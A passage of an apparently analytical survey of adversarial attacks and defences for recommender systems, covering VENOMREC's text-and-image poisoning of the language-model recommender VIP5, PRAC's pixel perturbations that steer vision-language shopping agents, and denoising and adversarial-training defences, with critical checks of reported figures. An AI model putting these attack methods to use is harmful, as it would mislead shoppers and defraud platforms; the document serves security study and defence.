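Another limitation is that the question tests whether the altered photo looks natural, not whether the change is imperceptible. A viewer who has never seen the product can only guess which photo came first by looking for signs of manipulation. If a diffusion model changed the shade of a shirt or redrew its buttons neatly, both versions would look genuine and the score would be close to 0.5, even if everyone could see that they differed. Studies in which listeners rated how much an altered song differed from the original come closer to measuring whether a change is imperceptible.

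An average of 0.5 can also hide large differences between pairs. Diffusion models tend to smooth out grain, so viewers may mistake the cleaner, altered photo for the original in some pairs and easily spot the alteration in others, and these results would cancel out in the average. Scores for each pair would reveal this. Also asking viewers whether the two photos show exactly the same product would test what matters most to a buyer.

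## Recommenders built on multimodal language models

The image attacks described so far target recommenders that turn a photo into a vector and calculate a score from it. Some newer recommenders instead pass the user's details and the products to a language model, which writes the recommendations. The photo is then only one part of the prompt, which may also include a written description of the product.

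### How VIP5 reads a photo

Geng, Tan and colleagues (2023) built such a recommender, *VIP5*, on a small version of the language model T5. A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a vector. To add a photo, VIP5 runs it through CLIP's image network. A small two-layer network then converts the resulting feature vector into two vectors the same size as the token vectors. VIP5 places these two image tokens directly after the tokens that name the product.

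A typical prompt identifies a user, lists some candidate products and asks for the best one. The model's attention layers let each token take in information from all the others, and this is where words and images mix. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of recommending an item made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, … is

P(item | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) · P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) · …

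VIP5 generates a list of recommendations with beam search, which keeps the 20 most likely partial answers at each step. A user's top 20 is therefore the model's entire output.

During training, the language model itself stays fixed. Geng and colleagues fine-tune only small added modules, under 4% of the parameters, on purchase records.

Adding photos improved the model's accuracy on all four Amazon data sets when it chose among 100 candidates, but brought no obvious improvement when it predicted a user's next purchase from earlier ones. Geng and colleagues left audio for future work, and the attacks below all use images.

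### Why changing only the photo may do little

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that these recommenders resist changes to a single type of content. If someone alters only a product's photo, the text still describes the product and keeps the combined representation from shifting much.

A simplified model shows how an item's text can limit an attack on its image. Suppose that a plain T-shirt has the text vector (1, 0) and the image vector (1, 0), that bestsellers lie in the direction (0, 1), and that the recommender averages text and image. An attacker who moved the image vector all the way to (0, 1) would bring the average only to (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the bestsellers. If the recommender gave the text three times as much weight as the image, the similarity would be only 0.32. Changing the text as well could raise it to 1.

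Unlike the weights in a simple average, though, attention weights depend on the content, so an altered image might also draw attention away from the text. The text may contain less information than the argument assumes, since several of VIP5's prompts identify a product only by a number and its photo. The model learns what the number stands for from purchase records.

### How VENOMREC alters text and image together

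The attacker does not have the shop's fine-tuned model but knows which public networks it builds on, such as CLIP and T5. The attacker uses these networks to assemble a stand-in encoder φ that turns a product's text and image into one vector.

The first step is to choose a target point. The attacker takes bestsellers from the same category as the promoted product, which shops often list publicly, averages their vectors and scales the result to length 1:

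z* = norm(average of φ(textⱼ, imageⱼ) over the bestsellers j)

Liu and Larson's expert attack imitated a single popular product, so its success depended heavily on that choice. An average of several bestsellers should be less sensitive to one bad pick. The attacker then tries to reduce

1 − cos(φ(text, image), z*)

The second step finds the parts of the product's content that matter most. The stand-in model's attention weights form a table with a row for each word and a column for each image patch. A word's score is the average of its row, and a patch's score is the average of its column. The attacker changes only the words and patches with the highest scores.

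The changes alternate between image and text. For the image, the attacker tries out several small changes to the features of the selected patches and finds the direction d that raises the cosine most. The features v then move a step of size η in that direction, staying within ε of their original values:

v ← clip(v + η · sign(d))

For the text, the attacker tries replacements for the selected words and keeps the one that brings the product closest to z*, rejecting any that read badly or no longer fit the picture. The attacker then recalculates the attention weights, because the important words and patches may have changed, and starts another round.

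### Poisoning through a few dozen accounts

Unlike Liu and Larson's attacks, VENOMREC is a poisoning attack, so it works only if the shop trains its model on the altered content. The attacker controls some user accounts and adds the promoted product, with its altered text and image, to their purchase histories alongside bestsellers. The shop then fine-tunes its model on data that includes these accounts. Guan and colleagues measured the product's exposure among the other users.

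The attacker therefore needs more than a merchant's control over a listing. The shop has to train its recommender on customers' reviews and photos, and the attacker's accounts need believable histories. But the number of accounts is small. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 0.1% of users, or about 39 accounts if the Clothing data had the 39,387 users that Geng and colleagues report. With half as many accounts, the promoted product reached the top five for about 3% of users. When the attacker controlled 0.7% of users, or about 276 accounts, it reached the top five for 85% of users.

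Guan and colleagues attacked VIP5 on three Amazon data sets (Clothing, Sports and Toys) and on MicroLens, a collection of short videos with 100,000 users. For comparison, they ran ten other attacks, including Liu and Larson's insider and expert attacks, which alter only the image. These are the exposure rates on the Amazon data:

| Attack | Clothing, ER@5 | Clothing, ER@20 | Sports, ER@5 | Sports, ER@20 | Toys, ER@5 | Toys, ER@20 |
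|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider attack | 0.0048 | 0.0871 | 0.0008 | 0.1653 | 0.0175 | 0.2579 |
| Expert attack | 0.0060 | 0.1252 | 0.0002 | 0.0880 | 0.0177 | 0.3200 |
| VENOMREC | 0.1158 | 0.7170 | 0.0846 | 0.5837 | 0.4065 | 0.8674 |

The table covers what the paper calls the few-shot setting. Results were similar in the zero-shot setting, which apparently used a prompt wording that the model had not seen in training. Across both settings, VENOMREC's mean ER@20 on the three Amazon data sets was 0.73, which was 0.52 higher than the strongest competitor in each case. The paper's conclusion mentions four data sets alongside this figure, but the average does not include MicroLens, where ER@20 was even higher, at 0.99 in the zero-shot setting.

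Most of this exposure is low on the list. On Clothing, the product was in the top 20 for 72% of users but in the top ten for only 26%. A shop that shows five recommendations would display the product to 12% of users.

The size of the candidate list also matters, but the paper does not state it. Before the attack, the model's HR@5 on Clothing was 0.14, close to the 0.13 and 0.15 that Geng and colleagues measured for choosing among 100 candidates and well above the 0.06 for predicting the next purchase. If there were 100 candidates and the promoted product was always one of them, chance would give an ER@5 of 0.05 and an ER@20 of 0.20. On those assumptions, VENOMREC's ER@5 would be about twice the chance level on Clothing and Sports and eight times on Toys, while the two image-only attacks would be below chance except in the top 20 on Toys.

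The paper reports that without an attack, the product's exposure is exactly zero on every data set and at every list length. If the product had been among 100 candidates for thousands of users, it would almost certainly have reached some top-20 lists. More likely, the product was not a candidate, or the paper sets the value to zero by definition. Either way, we can't tell how an unaltered product would have ranked.

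Promoting several products at once was much harder. When the attack promoted five, their average ER@20 on Clothing was 0.13. Guan and colleagues suggest that the products compete for the same places and that the poisoned accounts have less effect on each one. They also tested three filters on purchase histories and text, none of which examined the image. With these filters, ER@20 for a single promoted product was still 0.64 or higher.

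### How much of the effect comes from the image

Guan and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time on Clothing:

| What the attacker does | ER@5 | ER@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the unaltered product to purchase histories beside bestsellers | 0.0142 | 0.2669 |
| Also alters the image | 0.0349 | 0.4173 |
| Also alters the text, independently of the image | 0.0718 | 0.5617 |
| Alters image and text in turn, each adapted to the other | 0.1158 | 0.7170 |

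The fake histories alone gave an ER@20 of 0.27, twice that of the best competing attack. So over a third of the full effect in the top 20 came from a form of shilling that left the product's content unchanged.

The other three steps each added about 0.15. Altering only the image raised ER@20 from 0.27 to 0.42, which fits poorly with the claim that an image change does little while the text stays the same. The insider and expert attacks also alter only the image, but they reached just 0.09 and 0.13 on the same data. The fake histories that place the item beside bestsellers probably explain much of this difference, so the main comparison is weak evidence of how well text protects against image changes. A fairer test would give every attack the same histories.

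Results with a larger version of T5 also cast doubt on the explanation. On Clothing, the image-only attacks had an ER@20 of about 0.26 and a text-only attack had 0.29, compared with 0.49 for VENOMREC. On Toys, adding the unaltered product at random points in the purchase histories gave an ER@20 of 0.95, almost the same as VENOMREC's 0.96. VENOMREC was still ahead in the top five, with 0.66 against 0.50.

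The image and text changes may not push in the same direction. Guan and colleagues found that the cosine between the two changes was 0.05 on Clothing, 0.08 on Sports and 0.0003 on Toys, so they were nearly at right angles. The attack was most effective on Toys, where the cosine was closest to zero. Adapting the text and image to each other clearly helped on Clothing, but these figures are weak evidence that it helped by aligning the two changes.

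### Altered features without altered photos

VENOMREC has not been shown to work with photos that someone could upload. Guan and colleagues' algorithm changes image features that CLIP extracted beforehand. Neither the method section nor the appendix describes a step that turns the altered features back into a photo, and the paper shows no altered images.

An attacker would have to find pixel values that produce the desired features, which may be impossible within a small perturbation budget. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a similar image encoder and rarely managed to make an unrelated picture match a chosen target with small changes. A bestseller in the same category is a closer target, so the success rate could be higher, but the images might still produce only part of the shift that VENOMREC assumes.

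The limit ε also doesn't show whether the changes are visible, because it applies to features rather than pixels. Even a small change in features can require a visible change to the photo, though some invisible changes alter the features greatly. The paper reports FID scores of 37 to 43, worse than those of Chen and colleagues' diffusion images, but it is unclear which image files these scores describe.

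For the text, the paper gives ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. On Clothing, the altered text kept about 95% of the single words and 91% of the two-word sequences. That would be roughly one changed word in 20, which a reader without the original might not notice. But even a one-word change, such as "cotton" to "silk", can misdescribe the product, and the paper shows no examples of edited text. Its ROUGE scores for Clothing and Toys are also identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

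### Shopping agents that look at the page

Language models also choose products as shopping agents, which run outside the shop and operate a web browser for the user, often by looking at screenshots. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tests whether a seller can influence such an agent through an evasion attack that alters the pixels of a single product photo.

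Researchers built a web shop that shows five products of the same type. The attacker alters one photo, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker has full access to the agent's model but does not know where on the page the photo will appear or which products will surround it.

Seip and Hein's attack, PRAC, increases the attention that the model pays to the photo. For each token that the model writes, its attention layers distribute weights over everything in the prompt, including the parts of the screenshot. PRAC adjusts the photo to increase the average of

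log(attention on the target photo / attention on the whole screenshot)

The average covers the output tokens and attention layers that rely most on the image. To make the change work anywhere on the page, PRAC combines the gradients for all five positions and regularly replaces one of the competing products. The search runs for 500 steps on one position, then 2,500 on all five.

Seip and Hein tested four openly available models with five sets of instructions. The agent chose the target product 20.7% of the time with the original photo and 83.7% with the altered one. With the altered photo, the rate ranged from 64% to 99% depending on the model and the type of instructions. An attack with the same pixel budget that directly optimized the photo to produce the desired answer reached 61.1%. Printing "Choose this product" on the photo, which any shopper would see, reached 35.5%.

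The agents identified products by name and brand, so the page presumably gave them correct text that the attacker had not changed, and this text did not protect them when the perturbation redirected their attention. But the success rate was only 50.5% on a mock accommodation site with eight listings, which also showed ratings and prices, compared with 11.2% for unaltered photos. Seip and Hein say this test was harder because of the extra information, the smaller photos and the larger number of positions.

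The change was probably hard to see. It was limited to 8 units, half of Kurakin and colleagues' 16, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which uses a similar web shop, also classes 8 units as imperceptible. Seip and Hein expect people to notice nothing, or at most to think the photo is low quality. They base this on the size of the limit and its use in earlier work, which is weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

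The experiment also starts with the product already among the five on the page, so the attack does nothing for an item that the shop's own recommender or search engine ranks 5,000th. A seller might need two perturbations in the same photo, one to get the product onto the page and another to get it chosen.

### Agents whose models are private

PRAC carries over well between closely related models. Photos made for one model worked almost as well on three fine-tuned versions of the models tested. On a fourth, the success rate fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above the original 20%. A photo optimised for three open models together also worked on their fine-tuned versions. On two small proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, its results stayed within a few points of those for unaltered photos.

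Another approach may work on proprietary models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images so that several public CLIP models would mistake them for different pictures. The same images misled larger proprietary models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, a user asks which of three luxury watches to buy, and the assistant recommends the one in the altered image because it looks more premium. Success rates in the main tests ranged from 22% to 100%, but those tests covered misidentifying people and evading content filters, so they do not show how often an altered image would get a product recommended.

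In Seip and Hein's comparison, two attacks based on CLIP did not benefit the seller. One moved the photo's features towards those of a text describing the attacker's goal, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved them towards those of another picture. This difference may explain the conflicting results, but confirming it would require a direct comparison on the same product pages.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes an attack that tries to make an agent buy a product that exceeds the user's price limit. The attacker controls only the product image but also needs to know where it will appear on the screen. The paper presents this as a controlled benchmark rather than a claim about live shops. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) alter both the image and the text of a product to raise its position in a list ranked by a vision-language model. VENOMREC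 also combines image and text changes, but this attack targets the ranking directly and needs no poisoned accounts.

Sellers can also try to influence these models with visible edits. *Visual Persuasion* uses an image generator to change the lighting, background or composition of product photos step by step, to learn which versions a vision-language model is more likely to choose. A shop would find it hard to forbid such edits because they are also part of ordinary product photography.

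## Defences for recommenders that use images

Mutual proximity protects recommenders that list an item's nearest neighbours. VBPR and similar systems instead score each user-product pair, so researchers have looked for other defences. Most either change how the recommender is trained or clean the photo before the recommender processes it.

### Training with worst-case noise

AMR (Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation), which Jinhui Tang and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, applies adversarial training, or training on altered examples, to VBPR. For each of VBPR's training pairs, a product i that user u interacted with and a product j that the user did not, AMR first looks for the small changes Δᵢ and Δⱼ to the two products' image features that make the following error as large as possible:

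−ln σ(s′(u, i) − s′(u, j))

Here s′ is the score calculated from the altered features fᵢ + Δᵢ and fⱼ + Δⱼ. AMR then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

−ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)) − λ · ln σ(s′(u, i) − s′(u, j))

plus a penalty on large parameters. The first term is VBPR's usual error. The second is the error under the worst-case noise, and λ sets how much it counts.

Liu and Larson describe AMR as a method for improving recommendations in general. It was not designed to stop a merchant who uploads altered photos, and it trains with noise added inside the system, not to the pixels. This matters because, as Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Denoise to Protect*, a small change to a photo can cause a large change in its features, larger than any in AMR's training.

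Liu and Larson ran their attacks on AMR in the same two-stage test they had used for VBPR. These are the hit rates (HR@5):

| | VBPR, Amazon | AMR, Amazon | VBPR, Tradesy | AMR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, original photo | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| New product, insider attack | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| New product, expert attack | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
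| Ordinary test product, no attack | 0.0191 | 0.0289 | 0.0241 | 0.0381 |

AMR was more accurate than VBPR. Ordinary products that users had chosen reached the top five more than 50% more often. But the insider attack, in which the attacker had the AMR model itself, was nearly three times as successful on Amazon as without the defence, and more than three times as successful on Tradesy. Liu and Larson do not explain this. AMR may make better use of photos, which would help it predict purchases but also give an altered photo more influence.

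A shop can also harden the image network without changing the recommender. Anelli and colleagues replaced the usual network with versions trained to classify altered photos correctly, and tested 54 combinations of defence, attack and recommender. The hardened networks did not always protect the recommender from strong attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, even though the same training is known to protect classifiers. This is probably because VBPR uses a photo's features rather than its label, which also made TAaMR unreliable as an attack.

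### Compressing the photo

The simplest way to clean a photo is to discard fine detail. JPEG compression does this by describing each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounding off the faint ones. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. A normal image uses 8 bits per value, which gives 256 levels. Reducing this to 3 bits leaves 8 levels, about 36 units apart on the original scale.

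Rounding pixel values has limited effect as a defence. If an attacker shifts a value by 4 units, it has roughly a one in nine chance of rounding to a different level, but it then moves by the full 36 units between levels. The average shift over many pixels in a textured photo therefore stays about the same.

Liu and Larson applied five strengths of JPEG compression and six bit depths to the altered photos of 100 products. They looked for the mildest setting that brought a product's hit rate back to that of the original photo. For each attack, they tested all 12 combinations of three rankers, two shops and the two treatments. Some setting worked against the insider attack in only one combination, and against the expert attack in eight. Two of those eight were for VBPR on Tradesy, where the expert attack had not raised the hit rate.

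Some of the settings that worked were severe. Liu and Larson note that an image compressed to a tenth of its size, or stored with 2 or 3 bits, can be expected to show little or nothing of the product. A shop would also have to treat every photo this way, because it doesn't know which ones a merchant has altered. Liu and Larson did not measure how much accuracy the recommender would lose as a result. The treatments often failed even though the attackers had not prepared for compression, which made the test easier.

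### Rebuilding the photo and comparing it with the upload

A neural network can learn to remove perturbations more selectively. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* describes a framework of two networks that a shop can place in front of an existing recommender. The first, a denoiser T, rebuilds any photo x as T(x). It is trained on pairs of clean and perturbed photos to make the rebuilt photo match the clean one, both in its pixels and in the features that ResNet, the recommender's image network, computes at three depths. Matching the features matters because a perturbation too faint to see grows as it passes through the layers.

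The second network, a detector, turns the uploaded photo and its rebuilt version into vectors and measures the distance between them. If the upload was clean, the denoiser should have changed little, so the distance should be small. The detector flags a photo if the distance exceeds 0.2.

The main experiment was about sabotage, not promotion. The attacker altered photos so that products users had chosen would rank below products they had not. The researchers used a perturbation budget of 16 and ranked each user's held-back product among 100 others. These are the values of HR@10 on Amazon Men:

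| | No attack | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.426 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| AMR | 0.427 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| VBPR with denoiser | 0.426 | 0.410 | 0.089 |
| VBPR with denoiser and random resizing | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.272 |

The denoiser barely affected accuracy when there was no attack and nearly undid the one-step attack. Projected gradient descent was much harder to undo. With the denoiser alone, the hit rate under that attack was slightly below the 0.10 expected by chance. Shrinking each rebuilt photo by a random amount and padding it back to full size raised the rate to 0.27, well short of 0.43.

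The framework also reduced the effect of promotion attacks. With a budget of 32, the insider attack raised the average score of the promoted products by 7.13 without the defence and by 0.32 with it. For the expert attack, the defence cut the increase from 8.03 to 0.30. TAaMR with projected gradient descent kept more of its effect, with the increase falling from 11.67 to 1.58. The paper gives no hit rates for these attacks, and Liu and Larson's results on Tradesy showed that average scores are an unreliable guide to rank.

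The detector classified between 88% and 97% of photos correctly, depending on the data and the size of the perturbation. It rarely classified random noise as an attack. However, half the photos in the test were altered, and in a real shop the share would be tiny. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are altered, and the detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the unaltered ones. It would then flag 95 altered photos and nearly 5,000 unaltered ones.

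Some of the paper's other results look unreliable. In a second set of experiments, with DVBPR, every hit rate is about 1.112 times the corresponding one for VBPR, on both data sets and under every attack. Two recommenders with different image networks would not produce such a pattern, so the DVBPR results add no independent evidence. The NDCG scores for VBPR on clean Amazon Men photos are also too low for the reported hit rates. A hit in the top five scores at least 0.387, so an HR@5 of 0.312 requires an NDCG@5 of at least 0.121, but the paper reports 0.112.

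### AiD: preserving the scores

Merra and colleagues built a similar denoiser, called AiD (Adversarial Image Denoiser). It estimates the perturbation in a photo and subtracts it. In training, it tries to minimise

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ + η · average over users of (s(u, x) − s(u, x̂))²

where x is the clean photo, x̂ is the denoised one, f is the image network and s is the recommender's score. The first term preserves the image features. The second preserves each user's score, so AiD learns to correct the errors that matter most for the ranking. For the first half of the training, η is 0, which lets AiD concentrate on the features.

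The training data came from 200 products that Merra and colleagues attacked in two ways: with Liu and Larson's insider attack and with the white-box attack of Cohen and colleagues. They kept a tenth of these products, about 20, for the final test. The table shows how much each attack raised the products' average score with a budget of 4 and a single step:

| Data and attack | VBPR | VBPR with AiD | AMR | AMR with AiD |
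|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls, insider | 0.83 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| Amazon Boys & Girls, Cohen | 1.85 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Amazon Men, insider | 2.22 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 0.61 |
| Amazon Men, Cohen | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Pinterest, insider | 1.91 | 0.49 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Pinterest, Cohen | 1.89 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.33 |

AiD reduced the gain in every case, but it worked much better against the insider attack than against Cohen and colleagues' attack. On Boys & Girls, Cohen and colleagues' attack kept more than two thirds of its effect on VBPR. Merra and colleagues also conclude that AiD protects better than AMR, but score changes in two separately trained models are hard to compare because their scores may be on different scales.

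Ranks are a better basis for that comparison. Merra and colleagues divided the relative change an attack caused in the top-50 hit rate with a defence by the change it caused without one, so 0 is perfect protection and 1 is none. On Amazon Men, AiD scored 0.09 against the insider attack and 0.08 against Cohen and colleagues' attack, while AMR scored 0.43 and 0.48. On Pinterest, AiD scored 1.12 and 3.33, and AMR did worse. Merra and colleagues explain that these attacks had little effect on the undefended system, which makes the ratio unstable. The ratio also doesn't show whether the hit rate rose or fell, so 3.33 could mean that AiD pushed the products down the rankings.

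The insider attack's effect on scores stayed small in the test of stronger attacks, which used up to 8 steps and a budget of up to 16. But AiD had trained on attacks of the same types and strengths. Merra and colleagues do not report how accurately the system recommends products from ordinary photos after AiD has processed them, so any harm to honest sellers is unknown.

### Training against coordinated changes to photo and text

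Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) also use adversarial training in *Band Together*, but to stop promotion attacks on recommenders that use both photos and text. Their method is called Untargeted Adversarial Training with Multimodal Coordination (UAT-MC).

The training is untargeted because, in an evasion attack, the merchant can pick the product to promote after training. UAT-MC therefore treats every product as a possible target. Like AMR, it perturbs the features of both products in each training pair in whatever direction increases the error, but it also perturbs text features.

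The coordination addresses a problem with attacking two kinds of content at once. Xian and colleagues measured which users contributed most to the gradient for a product's image and which to the gradient for its text. The two groups overlapped only partly, with an average of 26% to 58% of their combined members in both. The change to the photo therefore appeals to some users and the change to the text to others, and the combined result is weaker than it could be. A model that trains against these weakened attacks may be unprepared for a better one. UAT-MC picks perturbations that increase

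error under attack + α · (cosine between the image and text gradients)

with one cosine for each product in the pair, so that both changes push in similar directions.

Xian and colleagues tested a version of VBPR that also uses text, and MMGCN, which spreads image and text information through a network of users and products. They promoted 100 products, one at a time, each with five interactions, and measured the share of users whose top 50 included the product. The table shows that share before and after their strongest attack, with the relative gain in brackets. The last column shows how much UAT-MC reduced Recall@10, the share of users whose held-back product appeared in their top ten.

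| Recommender and data | No defence | Uncoordinated training | UAT-MC | Recall@10 with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, Baby | 0.667% → 4.143% (+521%) | 0.622% → 2.451% (+294%) | 0.621% → 1.544% (+149%) | −5% |
| VBPR, Sports | 0.025% → 7.279% (+28,610%) | 0.025% → 0.029% (+14%) | 0.024% → 0.026% (+10%) | −13% |
| VBPR, Clothing | 0.036% → 1.438% (+3,839%) | 0.031% → 0.312% (+898%) | 0.030% → 0.038% (+28%) | −13% |
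| MMGCN, Baby | 0.622% → 3.421% (+450%) | 0.472% → 0.516% (+9%) | 0.479% → 0.520% (+9%) | −17% |
| MMGCN, Sports | 0.024% → 0.581% (+2,353%) | 0.035% → 0.044% (+25%) | 0.034% → 0.041% (+19%) | −18% |
| MMGCN, Clothing | 0.014% → 9.134% (+64,715%) | 0.014% → 0.036% (+149%) | 0.015% → 0.032% (+122%) | −8% |

The paper highlights the effect of coordination in two cases. For VBPR on Clothing, the attacker's gain is 3,839% with no defence, 898% with uncoordinated adversarial training and 28% with the coordinated version, UAT-MC. For MMGCN on Sports, the corresponding gains are 2,353%, 25% and 19%. Most of the protection therefore comes from adversarial training itself, and coordination adds much only for VBPR on Clothing and Baby.

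The percentages look large because the starting values are very small. On Clothing, the attack on VBPR put an average product in the top 50 for about 566 users without a defence, 123 with uncoordinated training and 15 with UAT-MC. On Sports with MMGCN, the corresponding numbers were about 207, 16 and 15, so coordination lowered the count by only about one user.

It is also unclear why coordination helped the defence so much on Clothing. Coordinating the two changes raised the share of users reached on the undefended VBPR only from 1.419% to 1.438%, and training against a barely stronger attack should not make such a difference. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since Xian and colleagues searched for the best weights for the adversarial terms.

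The attacker in these tests has full access to the recommender's parameters and gradients, which is the right test for adversarial training. But the attacker changes the image and text vectors directly, without having to produce a photo or a description. Each change is at most 10% of the vector's length, and the paper does not say what kind of photo would cause such a change. Liu and Larson's attacks had to change the pixels of an image.

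The 10% limit is also the largest change the model trained against. The defence was much weaker when the attacker exceeded the training limit. In the one-step attack on VBPR with Clothing, an attacker who used changes of 10% gained 523% against a model trained for 5%, compared with 27% against a model trained for 10%. Xian and colleagues did not test attacks above 10%.

### A retest on short videos

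Wang and colleagues tested AMR and UAT-MC against visible edits to the covers and titles of new short videos. Their ranker used image and text features of the cover, title and frames. The table shows how far the edits moved a video up the ranking, in percentile points. NDCG@10 measures accuracy for established videos, and Recall@100 measures it for new ones.

| Training | Attacker's gain | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos |
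|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2 | 0.0475 | 0.1133 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 0.0304 | 0.1485 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 0.0413 | 0.1418 |

AMR nearly eliminated the gain here, but it reduced accuracy for established videos by 36%. UAT-MC reduced accuracy by 13% and left more than half of the gain. Training for larger changes would presumably have given more protection, but beyond this budget the recommendations became far less accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that real edits move the features much further than any budget that preserves recommendation quality would allow. A faint perturbation may move them less, but an attacker optimises it to move them as far as possible.

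Wang and colleagues also tested captions and fonts that they had held back. The gain was 18.9 points with AMR and 19.5 with UAT-MC, slightly more than the 17.9 without a defence. They take this as a failure to protect against unseen edits. But neither method trains on edits, so the earlier edits were unseen too, and it is odd that AMR stopped those but not the held-back ones. This second test may have used versions trained with a smaller budget, which hardly reduced the gain in another experiment.

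Wang and colleagues also trained a model on actual edits, using the most effective ones found in a prepared collection. This cut the gain to 16.4 points and reduced accuracy about as much as UAT-MC did. With the held-back edits, the gain was 10.0 points. An earlier version penalised the model only when an edit raised a video's score, and the model learned to lower the score of anything that looked edited. A video whose creator had only repeated its title on the cover then lost 39.6 percentile points.

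### When the attacker knows about the defence

The two denoisers have the best results against faint perturbations in photos, but in both studies the attacker computed the perturbation as if the denoiser did not exist. An attacker who has a copy can simply include it in the calculation. With a denoiser T in front of the image network f, the score for an altered photo x′ is

score(u, x′) = s(u, f(T(x′)))

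The denoiser T is a neural network, so the gradient passes through it as it does through f, and the attacker can look for changes that raise the score after denoising. Random resizing makes the gradient noisier, but the attacker can average it over many random sizes. To get past the detector as well, the attacker can add a penalty that keeps the distance between the photo and its rebuilt version below 0.2. Liu and Larson warned in 2021 that an attacker who knows how a shop screens uploads can write a new objective that takes the screening into account.

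This test is needed to judge the denoisers, because the existing results only show that they remove the kinds of perturbation they learned to remove. Nobody has measured how many other perturbations within the same budget would pass through and still raise a product's rank. If there are few, a denoiser is a strong defence with almost no drawbacks, but if there are many, it works only until merchants find out about it. Keeping the denoiser secret may delay that, but Merra and colleagues have published their code, and a shop that uses a standard denoiser has the same problem as one that uses a standard image network. A defence that fails even against attackers who ignore it, as JPEG compression often did, doesn't need this further test. Hoedt and colleagues had already tried adapted attacks on mutual proximity in 2022, a year before either denoiser appeared.

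A defence can also limit what an attacker could gain with any edit, known or unknown. Wang and colleagues do this for short videos with a method called Evidence-First Ranking. It scores a new video mainly from its frames and lets the cover and title make only a small correction:

score(u, i) = h(u) · (zᵢ + γ · g · r)

The vector h(u) describes the user's taste and has length 1. The term zᵢ comes from the frames, while r comes from the cover and title and has length at most 1. The gate g, a number between 0 and 1, depends on how well the cover and title match the frames. The score therefore stays within γ of the score from the frames alone, whatever cover and title a creator chooses.

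With γ at 0.02, the visible edits gained 5.4 percentile points instead of 29.2. Wang and colleagues also proved that no edit to the covers and titles in their test could have gained more than 7.5 on average. NDCG@10 for established videos, which keep their old ranker, fell by 4%. Recall@100 for new videos rose from 0.113 to 0.170, because the frames alone predicted viewers' choices better than the frames, covers and titles together. On a second data set, recall stayed about the same.

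Wang and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows how the method works and alters the frames. Replacing 5% of a video with footage from a popular one gained about 3 points, and replacing half of it gained about 24. They argue that a ranker should respond to such a change because the video really is different. They did not test faint changes to the frames, which the guarantee does not cover. The method also needs content that is hard to fake, which a second-hand coat listed with a single photo lacks.

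## What is known about live platforms

Large services disclose much less about their recommenders than the makers of Soundpark did. The services' help pages and engineering papers suggest that an item's content matters most in the first days or weeks after upload, and that even then it is one input among several.

### How music services place new songs

SoundCloud, where musicians upload their own tracks, offers to match new songs to listeners by sound. According to its *Amplify tracks to reach 100+ listeners*, an "audio algorithm" recommends a new track to around 100 people whose listening profiles fit it. The artist must be a paying subscriber and opt in, and the track must be one to ten minutes long and at most 14 days old. SoundCloud tells artists that this works even for a track with no plays. It does not disclose which audio features it uses.

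An attacker might gain little from fooling this algorithm, because every eligible track is supposed to reach about 100 people anyway. A perturbation would mainly change who hears the song. SoundCloud's *Introducing Buzzing Playlists*, which seems to describe the same feature under an earlier name, says the top tracks then reach up to 1,000 listeners and may be placed on playlists based on fan engagement. A song first played to people unlikely to enjoy it would probably do badly at that stage.

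*Let's Get It Started* (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that the French service Deezer uses for new albums. The network predicts the vector an album would have after a week of listening data, based on information such as its artist and label, plus any plays and likes so far. The inputs described do not include audio, so altering the sound would apparently have no effect here. Deezer updates the predictions every four hours, and albums leave the pool of new releases after seven days.

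NetEase Cloud Music, one of China's largest streaming services, uses audio when it ranks songs. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The system groups the audio vectors of all songs into clusters and records which cluster each song belongs to. It then subtracts the cluster's centre from the song's vector and clusters again, using both the remainder and the centre. After several rounds, each song has a short list of cluster numbers. The system does the same for text, and for audio and text together. The ranking model learns a vector for each cluster number from users' behaviour, so it can apply what it has learned about similar songs to a new song as soon as it is added.

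With this design, an attacker's perturbation has an effect only if it moves the song into at least one different cluster, which gives the song vectors learned from different songs. The text and the listening records would still affect the ranking.

Large services use many methods to find candidate songs before ranking them. The music app in *Gryphon* (2026) used more than 15, which together supplied 10,000 songs per request, and 3,000 of those went on to the final ranker. In May 2026, NetEase tested an additional method based on several kinds of content. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports that it increased the time users spent playing songs by 1.0%. An attacker who fooled a method like this would get a song into the candidate pool, but the usual ranking stages would still determine its final rank.

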